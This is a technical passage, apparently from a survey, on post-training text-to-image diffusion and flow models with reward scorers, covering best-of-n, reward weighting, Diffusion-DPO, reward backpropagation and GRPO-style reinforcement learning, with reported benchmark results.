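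Even a small $n$ helps weaker generators a lot. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, Guimarães and Perona (2026) used ImageReward to select images for GenEval prompts and had people rate how well the selected images matched the prompts.

| Generator | One image | Best of 4 | Progressive pruning, same number of denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.431 | 0.594 | 0.624 |
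| SDXL | 0.531 | 0.682 | 0.713 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.787 | 0.831 | 0.841 |

The last column shows a way to search that uses less compute. At every denoising step, the generator's output also gives an estimate of the finished image, which the system can score. Guimarães and Perona start with eight noise samples, keep four after a quarter of the steps and two after half. This takes as much compute as $8 \times \tfrac14 + 4 \times \tfrac14 + 2 \times \tfrac12 = 4$ full generations. Like Probe-Select, it works because the content of an image is largely settled early.

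Searching harder for a high score can produce images that match their prompts less well. Guimarães and Perona also tested DSearch, a tree search that repeatedly branches from promising half-finished images. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the same budget, DSearch reached a higher average ImageReward score than best-of-4 (0.783 against 0.655), but people rated its images as matching the prompts less well (0.514 against 0.594). SDXL showed the same pattern.

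### Training on the generator's own best images

A developer can instead pay for the search once, by training the generator on its own scored samples. Filtering keeps the samples above some threshold and trains on them in the ordinary way. Reward-weighted likelihood keeps every sample but gives the better ones more weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x \sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\,w(x,c)\;\ell_\theta(x,c)\,\big].$$

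Here $\ell_\theta$ is the generator's usual training loss on image $x$. Filtering sets $w$ to 1 or 0, and Lee and colleagues used the score itself. A steeper choice is

$$w(x,c) = \exp(\kappa z), \qquad z = \frac{r(x,c) - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. If $\ell_\theta$ were an exact negative log-likelihood, the lowest loss would belong to the reference distribution multiplied by $w$ and rescaled. That is also the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta = s/\kappa$. With the squared error that diffusion and flow-matching models use, the match is only approximate.

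Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, applied this to BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that can write out its reasoning before it draws. They chose the method because reinforcement learning with fresh samples would need a full pass through this large model at every denoising step. They wrote prompts for things BAGEL often gets wrong (relative positions, orientation, rendered text, counts and structural details) and had a language model expand the list to about 3,500 prompts. BAGEL then produced about 100 reasoning texts and images per prompt, or 357,300 samples in all, for a single round of training.

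They set $\kappa$ to 5. A sample with average reward got a weight of 1, and the best samples got up to 262, so failures had almost no influence. Filtering with a threshold is similar but did worse on every benchmark they report.

#### Why accuracy within a prompt matters

Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to every image made for "a red apple" and 0.2 to every image made for "seven forks to the left of a teapot". It may separate good images from bad ones fairly well over the whole dataset, because apples are easier to draw. But weighting training images by these scores would only make the generator train more on apples. Correct fork images would get no more weight than incorrect ones, so the generator wouldn't learn to draw seven forks.

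Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues took pairs of images for the same prompt, one better than the other, and counted how often each scorer ranked the better one higher. They determined which image was better from three sources: GenEval's object detector applied to BAGEL's images, human ratings from GenAI-Bench, and a new human study of 300 of their own training images.

| Scorer | GenEval detector | GenAI-Bench ratings | Ratings of training images |
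|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, "Yes" against "No" | 75.0% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| ImageReward | 63.0% | 70.7% | 60.8% |
| PickScore | 57.7% | 71.8% | 65.1% |
| CLIPScore | 58.9% | 61.6% | 55.3% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 50.7% | 63.0% | 51.7% |

Pooling images from different prompts can make a scorer look more accurate. On GenAI-Bench, the Qwen scorer ranked a good image above a bad one 85.4% of the time when the two could come from different prompts. In the new human study, individual annotators agreed with the rest of the group on 94.4% of the pairs, so even the best scorer is well short of human accuracy. With a cut-off of 0.5, that scorer also missed more than half of the images the detector marked as wrong.

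#### What the weighting achieved

Training with this scorer raised BAGEL's GenEval score from 0.78 to 0.83 when the model reasoned before generating an image. Unweighted training on the same samples reached 0.79, and repeated runs of the original model without reasoning had a standard deviation of 0.006, so the weighting probably helped. Scores for long, detailed prompts and for world knowledge changed by no more than the noise.

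The score for rendered text rose from 0.020 to 0.189 with reasoning, still below the 0.244 that BAGEL already reaches without it. Training the model to draw directly from the prompt raised that 0.244 to 0.444 with unweighted samples and 0.475 with weighted ones, so most of the gain came from the samples themselves rather than the weighting.

Diversity fell from 0.209 to 0.141 in the reasoning mode, and to 0.143 without weighting. A generator trained on its own output can evidently lose variety even when the scorer is not used.

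The choice of prompts also affects how much a generator can learn from a scorer. If the generator always succeeds or always fails on a prompt, its images get similar scores and provide little training signal. The scorer marked all of BAGEL's images correct for 4.7% of the weakness-targeted prompts, compared with 20.4% of a set written in GenEval's style. Training on the weakness-targeted set gave slightly higher GenEval scores than training on the GenEval-style set (0.83 against 0.82) and much better text rendering. But a third of the weakness-targeted prompts call for rendered text and none of the GenEval-style prompts do. Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of targeting weaknesses.

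Repeated rounds of selection can make a generator worse. Xu and colleagues tested RAFT, a 2023 method that generates new images in each round, keeps those with the highest scores and trains on them. With ImageReward as the scorer, people preferred the trained model's images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 49.9% of comparisons after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and ran RAFT themselves, but their choice of settings is unlikely to fully explain such a steep decline.

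### Training on pairs without a scorer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains on preference pairs and skips the reward model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives it from the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Solving that policy's formula for the reward, with $Z(c)$ as its rescaling constant, gives

$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c).$$

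Any generator therefore implies a reward, namely how much more likely it makes each image than the reference does. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss removes $Z(c)$, which is the same for both images in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_w \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_l \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l \mid c)}\right).$$

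A diffusion model can't easily compute the probability of a finished image, because many different denoising paths lead to it. Diffusion-DPO replaces the probabilities with denoising errors. It adds noise to both images and measures the squared error of the noise prediction. Let $e_\theta^w$ and $e_\theta^l$ be the trained model's errors on the preferred and rejected images, and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w$ and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l$ those of the frozen reference. The loss that Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) give in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization* then has the form

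$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(-k\,\big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\big]\Big),$$

where $k$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Suppose all four errors start at 0.100 and $k$ is 1,000. The loss is then 0.69. If training lowers the error on the preferred image to 0.098 and raises it on the rejected one to 0.101, the loss falls to 0.05. Only the difference counts, so the loss can also fall when the model gets worse at denoising both images, provided it gets worse faster on the rejected one.

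(D3PO, a close variant, takes its noisy images from the generator's own denoising run, as *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes.)

Without a scorer, the developer has one network fewer to train and run, doesn't need fresh samples, and can't amplify a scorer's errors. But the generator learns only from the images in the dataset, so it gets no feedback on new kinds of mistakes that appear during training, which a scorer could rate. Human preference pairs also mix appeal with correctness, with or without a scorer.

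Diffusion-DPO beats supervised fine-tuning on automatic measures. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's average ImageReward score on Pick-a-Pic prompts from 0.51 to 0.76, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.58. Diffusion-DPO left the LAION aesthetic score unchanged at 5.99. The paper's own method, a variant that uses a different divergence, reached an ImageReward score of 0.86 and was also preferred in the paper's user study.

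#### Pairs that a scorer labels

Developers can use the scorer to choose the preferred image in each pair, as Wang and colleagues did when they trained SDXL with UnifiedReward. This makes pairs easy to produce and lets them come from the current generator, but the labels reflect the scorer's biases.

Zhao and colleagues criticise this kind of labelling as opaque and open to reward hacking, and they build more informative pairs. One VLM criticises an image, a second turns the criticism into editing instructions, and an image model follows them. The original and edited images form a pair for Diffusion-DPO. Because the edit keeps most of the picture, the flaw should be easier to isolate than in a pair of unrelated images.

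However, only about 60% of the edited images scored higher than the originals on ImageReward. Zhao and colleagues reverse the label on the others, so a reward model still determines which image in every pair is labeled as better. They also evaluated the trained generators with reward models, which makes it hard to tell how much the critiques reduce the problem they were meant to solve.

### Sending the gradient into the generator

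If the scorer is differentiable, a developer can connect it to the generator and treat the two as a single network. The chain rule gives the effect of each generator weight on the score:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_\theta, c) = \left(\frac{\partial x_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_\theta} .$$

The right-hand factor is the scorer's gradient with respect to the pixels. The left-hand factor, which measures how the generator's weights affect each pixel, is hard to compute because producing an image takes dozens of passes through the same network.

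#### ReFL

Xu and colleagues' ReFL (reward feedback learning) avoids most of those passes. One round of training for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 40 denoising steps, works as follows:

1. The generator takes an ordinary training step on real images and captions.
2. The program picks a prompt, a sample of noise and a random stopping point among the last ten denoising steps.
3. The generator denoises up to that point, and the program stores nothing for the gradient.
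4. The generator makes one more prediction, this time with gradients, and the program jumps straight from it to an estimate of the finished image.
5. ImageReward scores the estimate, and the gradient flows back through the scorer and that one prediction to update the weights.

The stopping point has to be late because early estimates are too blurry to judge. Xu and colleagues scored the estimates at every step and found that all scores were low up to step 15. Better images began to stand out after that, but the scores didn't distinguish them reliably until about step 30.

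ReFL chooses the step at random because training was unstable and gave bad results when it always used the last one. That instability may be specific to ReFL's setup, since Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used only the last step and did slightly better than ReFL. They trained a small LoRA adapter, which may be harder to destabilise, though neither team tested this explanation.

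The ordinary training step on real images slows overfitting to the scorer because it penalizes changes that raise the score but make the generator worse at denoising real photographs. Like a KL penalty, this limits how far the generator can drift.

On real users' prompts, people preferred ReFL's images to the original generator's in 58.8% of comparisons. The figure was 55.2% for a filtering method that labels bad images as "weird" in their captions, and 39.5% for Lee and colleagues' reward weighting.

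#### DRaFT and AlignProp

DRaFT, a method by Clark and colleagues, backpropagates the scorer's gradient through all the denoising steps, while DRaFT-K does so through only the last $K$. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with HPSv2 as the reward, using 50 denoising steps, and measured the average HPSv2 score on test prompts.

| Training method | Steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 score |
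|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.270 |
| DRaFT | All 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-30 | Last 30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT-10 | Last 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | Last 5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-1 | Last 1 | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | Last 1, averaged over several noise samples | 0.354 |
| ReFL | One, chosen from the last 20 | 0.343 |

The full gradient is exact, but it performed worst. The chain rule multiplies one matrix of derivatives per step, so small amplifications compound. If each step enlarged the gradient by 10%, fifty steps would enlarge it more than a hundredfold. Clark and colleagues observed gradients exploding in this way, and clipping them closed only part of the performance gap.

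DRaFT-LV reduces the randomness of the one-step gradient by adding fresh noise to the finished image, denoising it again and including the additional gradients. This made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1 for around 10% more computation.

Training on the gradient from only the last step still changes the whole image, because the generator uses the same weights at every step. When Clark and colleagues switched on the trained adapter only near the end of sampling, the images hardly changed. The adapter had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to have a noticeable effect.

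Memory is the other obstacle to using many steps, because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate values of every layer at every step. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimate that this would take about 1 TB for one image with Stable Diffusion. Training a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights halves the requirement. Gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the values and recomputes the rest, cuts it to 15 GB but roughly doubles the computation per update.

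With the memory problem solved, AlignProp could use the full gradient, but the generator collapsed within two epochs and produced the same image for every prompt. Backpropagating through a random number of steps between 0 and 50 at each update prevented this and gave the best alignment in the paper's human evaluations.

Prabhudesai and colleagues argue that a short gradient may fail to change what an image depicts, since early denoising steps determine content and late ones determine detail. Clark and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but they measured HPSv2 scores, which a generator can raise by changing style. Training on several scorers together did improve content in at least one of their cases. The trained generator almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original followed it less than half the time. Comparing short and long gradients on counts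 and spatial relations would be a better test.

#### Fast learning and invisible gains

Clark and colleagues used the scorer's gradient to maximise the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method for diffusion models. DDPO trains on only one number per image, its score. The gradient indicates whether raising or lowering each of the 786,432 colour values in a 512-by-512 image would increase the score, so training doesn't rely on trial and error to find which changes help.

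Those directions lead to a higher score, whether or not a person would see an improvement. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and the score's gradient has an average magnitude of 0.0005 per value. Shifting every value by 1/255 in whichever direction raises the score, a change no viewer would notice, would add about 1.5 to the score if the scorer responded linearly. A generator can't adjust each pixel independently, because the same weights produce all its images, but it can learn textures and colours that have a similar effect. A method that uses only the score, without its gradient, could reinforce such patterns only after producing them by chance.

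Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by training a generator with the gradient of an image classifier, so that the classifier would label pictures made for the prompt "mouse" as cats. The animals kept their mouse-like shapes but acquired cat-like textures.

A milder version of this occurs with ordinary scorers. Training against HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV raised the HPSv2 score by 0.084, while training against PickScore raised the HPSv2 score by only 0.018. Much of the gain is therefore specific to the scorer that supplied the gradient. Some of that scorer-specific gain is legitimate, because the two scorers favour different styles, but it can't be separated from the rest without human ratings. Training against the aesthetic predictor improved the images at first, but then the generator produced nearly the same picture every time. Randomly disabling 95% of the scorer's units during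 training didn't prevent this collapse.

These three gradient methods date from 2023 and used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) still describes the approach as clearly faster and often better in final performance. But Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning for their 2026 generator experiments, as do DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. Best-of-$n$, reward weighting and Diffusion-DPO have changed less and remain in use in the 2025 and 2026 studies above.

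## Reinforcement learning that uses only the value of the score

Reinforcement learning needs only the value of the score, so unlike reward backpropagation, it can use scorers that aren't differentiable, such as text-recognition software, object detectors and checklists answered only yes or no. The generator makes several images, the scorer rates them, and training makes the choices that led to the higher-scoring images more likely.

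### Denoising as a series of decisions

Making a choice more likely requires a formula for its probability, but for a diffusion model the probability of a whole image is too hard to compute. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), which avoids this problem by treating every denoising step as a separate decision.

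Let $z_0$ be the starting noise, $z_1, z_2, \dots$ the partly denoised images and $z_K$ the finished image. At each step, the policy receives the prompt $c$, the step number and the current image $z_k$, and its action is the next image $z_{k+1}$. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is $r(z_K, c)$. In a standard diffusion sampler, the network predicts an average next image $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $s_k$:

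$$p_\theta(z_{k+1} \mid z_k, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(z_k, c),\; s_k^2 I\big).$$

This is a simple formula, so the probability of each step is exact and cheap to compute.

The aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(z_K,c)]$. Changing the weights $\theta$ changes the reward only by changing how often each path from noise to image occurs. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient is

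$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(z_K,c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_0,\dots,z_K \mid c)\,\big].$$

The probability of a path is the probability of the starting noise, which doesn't depend on $\theta$, times the probabilities of all the steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which gives the DDPO update:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(z_K,c)\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{k+1} \mid z_k, c)\Big].$$

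The reward appears only as a number, so the update never differentiates the scorer.

Suppose the network predicts an average of 0.50 for one value in the next image, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the sampler produces 0.56. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the prediction is $(0.56 - 0.50)/0.1^2$, or 6. The update pushes the prediction up towards 0.56 if the finished image gets a reward of 1, and down if it gets −1. A single image gives very little evidence about whether 0.56 was a good choice, because thousands of other values varied at the same time, so the method depends on averaging over many images.

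This update is valid only for images from the current generator. To take several updates from one batch, Black and colleagues multiply each step's term by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one and limit how far the ratio can move from 1.

"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" tested DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three rewards: the LAION aesthetic score, a small file size after JPEG compression, and a large file size. On all three, DDPO reached higher rewards than repeated rounds of reward-weighted training with the same number of scored images. In another experiment, a VLM described each image, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt. The original generator never succeeded at some of these prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on such a prompt alone would probably never improve the results, because all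 the images would fail. The results did improve when the training set also contained easier prompts about animals and activities.

### Adding a KL penalty

DDPO has no term that keeps the generator close to its starting point. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, added one. The KL divergence between the new and original distributions of finished images is too hard to compute, but the sum of the divergences at each step is an upper bound on it:

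$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta(z_k,c) - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_k,c)\|^2}{2 s_k^2}\right].$$

The right-hand side can be larger because two generators can reach the same image by different paths. Each term is the squared distance between the two networks' predictions, scaled by the noise at that step. Writing $D_k$ for that term, the DPOK update is

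$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(z_K,c)\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{k+1} \mid z_k,c) \;-\; \beta \sum_k \nabla_\theta D_k\Big].$$

To save computation, this leaves out the part of the exact gradient that accounts for how the weights affect which partly denoised images the generator produces.

Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, with a separate run for each of four prompts. Eight raters preferred the results to those of reward-weighted training, for both alignment and image quality. Without the penalty, the generator trained on "A green colored rabbit" could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. In a larger run on 183 prompts, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.35. Both scores were measured on the training prompts, so they don't show how well the improvement carries over to new prompts.

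### Why flow models need added noise

Flow-matching generators normally use no randomness after the starting noise. Each step is $z_{k+1} = z_k + u\Delta$, where $u = v_\theta(z_k, t, c)$ is the predicted direction and $\Delta$ is the step length. The same starting noise always leads to the same image, so a step has no alternative outcomes that training could make more or less likely. The Gaussian formula for a step's probability also no longer applies.

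Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, published the same solution in the same month. They add fresh noise at every step and remove some of the old noise to compensate. With $t$ running from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image, the Flow-GRPO step is

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + u\Delta \;-\; \frac{\eta_t^2\,\Delta}{2(1-t)}\,\hat n \;+\; \eta_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;\epsilon, \qquad \hat n = z_k - t\,u, \qquad \eta_t = a\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{t}} .$$

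Here $\epsilon$ is the fresh Gaussian noise, $\hat n$ is the network's estimate of the original noise in the mixture, and $a$ sets the amount of randomness. At $t = 0$ the formula makes $\eta_t$ infinite, so the first step needs a separate value. If the steps are short enough, the partly denoised images have the same distribution at every $t$ as they would without the added noise.

For example, in the middle of a ten-step run, with $t = 0.5$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $a = 0.7$, the mixture contains 0.5 units of the original noise. The ordinary step lowers this to 0.4, and the correction lowers it to 0.351. The fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.221, so the total noise is $\sqrt{0.351^2 + 0.221^2}$, or about 0.415, close to the intended 0.4. The excess shrinks as the steps get shorter.

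Liu and colleagues accept this kind of error to speed up training. They generate training images in ten steps, although the finished generator uses 40. The ten-step images have visible flaws, such as shifted colours and blurred details, but training depends only on which images in a group are better. Going from 40 steps to ten made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Five steps gave no consistent further gain.

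The amount of noise, set by $a$, also matters. With $a = 0.1$, the images varied too little and the reward rose slowly, while $a = 0.7$ worked well. Far too much noise ruined the images and reduced the reward to zero. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) proposes a training method that keeps the deterministic sampler instead.

### The GRPO update

Both methods take their training rule from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which developers first used for language models. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of $G$ images, and each image's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

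$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the steps behind the last image more likely and those behind the other three less likely. With the raw rewards, it would have made the steps behind all four more likely.

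Each image's score is compared only with those of other images for the same prompt, which avoids the bias towards easy prompts that reward weighting can have. However, if all the images for a prompt get the same score, they provide no training signal. If the scores are close but not equal, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the small differences.

Let $\rho_{i,k}$ be the ratio of a step's probability under the current weights to its probability when the generator made the image. The GRPO objective is

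$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GK}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,k}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,k},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,k}\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_{i,k} = \frac{p_\theta(z^i_{k+1} \mid z^i_k, c)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(z^i_{k+1} \mid z^i_k, c)} .$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. When an image has a positive advantage, the first term stops rewarding any further increase once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$. When the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding any further decrease below $1-\varepsilon$. If a step's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and training can still correct it. The limits are very tight for images: Xue and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001. (GRPO-Guard, a later variant, tries to correct a weakness in how this clipping works.)

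### Results with and without the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards, using groups of 24 images. The first reward used GenEval's object detector and gave partial credit, so an image with three giraffes instead of the requested four earned 0.75. The second compared the text in the image with the requested text, letter by letter. The third was PickScore. They also measured image quality and ImageReward scores on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts.

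| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | Image quality (DeQA) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval detector | No | GenEval 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval detector | Yes | GenEval 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | Text 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | Text 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
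| PickScore | No | PickScore 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | PickScore 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the penalty, the generator scored about as well on the trained task and kept nearly all of its image quality, although training took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude from the training curves that the penalty does more than stopping early would. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, the quality scores did not drop, but different starting noise led to almost the same picture.

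The GenEval score of 0.95 overstates the improvement in ordinary use, because the same detector supplied the reward and scored the test, and the training prompts came from the same templates as the test prompts. But the improvement did extend beyond the training prompts, at least on automatic measures. The generator's score rose from 0.64 to 0.90 on 20 kinds of object absent from training. Although it trained on counts from two to four, its accuracy on five or six objects rose from 13% to 48%. On T2I-CompBench++, which uses different objects and relations, its score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and its score for number from 0.593 to 0.675, while its texture score fell slightly.

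Xue and colleagues left out the KL penalty by default because they saw little difference without it, but their rewards did not come from a detector. A detector does not reward natural-looking images, so only the penalty protects image quality. HPS and CLIP, the image rewards in DanceGRPO, respond to the whole image. Even so, Xue and colleagues found that different starting noise tended to give similar images after training. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS alone, its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding CLIP as a second reward raised it to 0.687. The penalty may therefore seem unnecessary when results are judged mainly by the reward.

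### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT, the method that Su and colleagues used to compare their scorers, doesn't need step probabilities. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also uses it and gives its formulas. The generator makes a finished image and the scorer rates it. The program then adds a known amount of noise to that image, as in pretraining, so it can calculate the correct direction $v$ from the noise to the image.

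Let $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the direction predicted by the generator that made the image, and $v_\theta$ the prediction of the generator in training. The method combines them into a positive and a negative prediction, with a constant $b$ that sets the strength:

$$v^{+} = (1-b)\,v_{\mathrm{old}} + b\,v_\theta, \qquad v^{-} = (1+b)\,v_{\mathrm{old}} - b\,v_\theta .$$

The two lie at equal distances on opposite sides of $v_{\mathrm{old}}$. Each image gets a weight $\tilde r$ between 0 and 1, which is higher if it scored well within its group, and the loss is

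$$\mathcal{L} = \tilde r\,\|v^{+} - v\|^2 + (1-\tilde r)\,\|v^{-} - v\|^2 .$$

For a good image, the first term dominates and pulls $v_\theta$ towards the direction that leads to the image. For a bad one, the second term pulls the mirror-image prediction there, which pushes $v_\theta$ away. Expanding the squares shows that, for a single example, the loss is lowest at

$$v_\theta = v_{\mathrm{old}} + \frac{2\tilde r - 1}{b}\,(v - v_{\mathrm{old}}).$$

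In an example with $b = 1$, the old prediction for a single value is 1.0 and the correct direction is 1.4. An image with a weight of 0.8 moves the target for $v_\theta$ to 1.24, a weight of 0.5 leaves it at 1.0, and a weight of 0.2 moves it to 0.76.

The loss uses only the finished image, its prompt and its reward. Developers can therefore generate images with any sampler, including a fast deterministic one, and don't have to store the intermediate steps or calculate their probabilities. They still have to generate and score every training image. Unlike filtering, which also trains on finished images, the method learns from bad images as well as good ones.

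Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to train FLUX.2-dev, and the model's Arena rating rose from about 1,133 to 1,202. A 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The higher rating is stronger evidence than a rise in the training reward, because it comes from blind votes by users. But the gain also depends on the rewards they combined, so it doesn't show whether DiffusionNFT works better than GRPO.

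### Which denoising steps deserve the credit

Flow-GRPO gives every step in generating an image the same advantage. If an early step places a cat on the wrong side of a chair and the later steps render both perfectly, training discourages all the steps equally. These errors in assigning credit average out over many images, but they make learning slower and noisier.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-GRPO*, estimate the value of early steps by continuing each partly denoised image in several ways. They start eight paths for a prompt, split each into three at the second denoising step, and split each of those into two at the fourth, which gives 48 finished images. The value of a partly denoised image is the average reward of the finished images that descend from it, six for each of the original eight paths. They calculate advantages at each stage by comparing the images at that stage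 with one another. If later randomness spreads the rewards with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average of six independent continuations has a standard deviation of only about 0.24.

Splitting takes little extra computation, because the network makes one prediction for the shared image and the program then adds different noise for each branch. Lyu and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore this way. The model's average score was 22.04 before training, 23.65 after training with Flow-GRPO, and 24.24 after training with the tree. PickScore was both the reward and the measure, so the result shows more effective optimisation but not necessarily better images. In a separate experiment with three rewards, splitting early led to higher text accuracy than splitting later (0.938 against 0.903), with the same number of finished images.

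Another approach is to give different steps different rewards. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides denoising into three stages according to the noise level and how quickly the image's CLIP match to the prompt is changing. The first stage rewards distance from the starting noise, which encourages the generator to leave the noisy phase quickly. The preference reward applies only in the middle stage, along with a term that encourages variety. The last stage favours stable convergence, because Yan and colleagues expect further optimisation then to exaggerate small details. They report reward scores about 27% higher, but a percentage is hard to interpret when a score has no natural zero.

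In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) argue almost the opposite, that a small change in the early steps affects the finished image more than a small change later. They therefore start by training a few early steps and add others over time. Their mathematical argument is about how far the output can move, and it relies on simplifying assumptions.

These positions can be reconciled, because early steps can have the largest influence on an image even though the reward of any single image gives little information about them. Yan and colleagues withhold the preference reward from the early steps, while Lyu and colleagues estimate it more accurately. An experiment by Xue and colleagues favours keeping the early steps. The first 30% of steps contributed disproportionately to the improvement, but training on them alone did worse than training on all the steps. Xue and colleagues settled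 on skipping a random 40% of steps in each update, which saves computation without deciding in advance which steps matter.

### Generators that produce image tokens

Some generators represent an image as a sequence of discrete tokens and produce them one at a time, as a language model produces words. Reinforcement learning is simpler with these generators because they already output a probability for every possible next token and sample randomly from those probabilities. Developers can use the token probabilities directly in the GRPO ratio, without adding noise or correcting for it. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) lists several systems that use GRPO with such generators. One of them, T2I-R1, trains the model's written reasoning and its image tokens in the same loop.

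The reward still arrives only at the end, and generation may involve many more decisions than the ten steps of a Flow-GRPO run. According to *Learning What to Trust* (2025), training these generators with GRPO led to contradictory gradients and unstable entropy (the spread of the token probabilities), problems that another method, STAGE, had to address.

### Comparison with reward backpropagation

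Learning from only the value of the score takes many more images than learning from its gradient, which is why DDPO raised the aesthetic score much more slowly than Clark and colleagues' gradient method. A Flow-GRPO group needs 24 images, each generated in ten steps, for a total of 240 predictions, and the update computes gradients for all of them. ReFL needs at most 40 predictions for one image and computes a gradient for only one of them.

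Memory is less of a problem for reinforcement learning because the gradient is a sum over steps. A program can calculate one step's contribution, discard the intermediate values and go on to the next. Fan and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly to save memory.

Xue and colleagues compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, training separately on HPS-v2.1 and on the CLIP score. The table gives each model's result on the score it was trained to raise.

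| Method | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO, with new images during training | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

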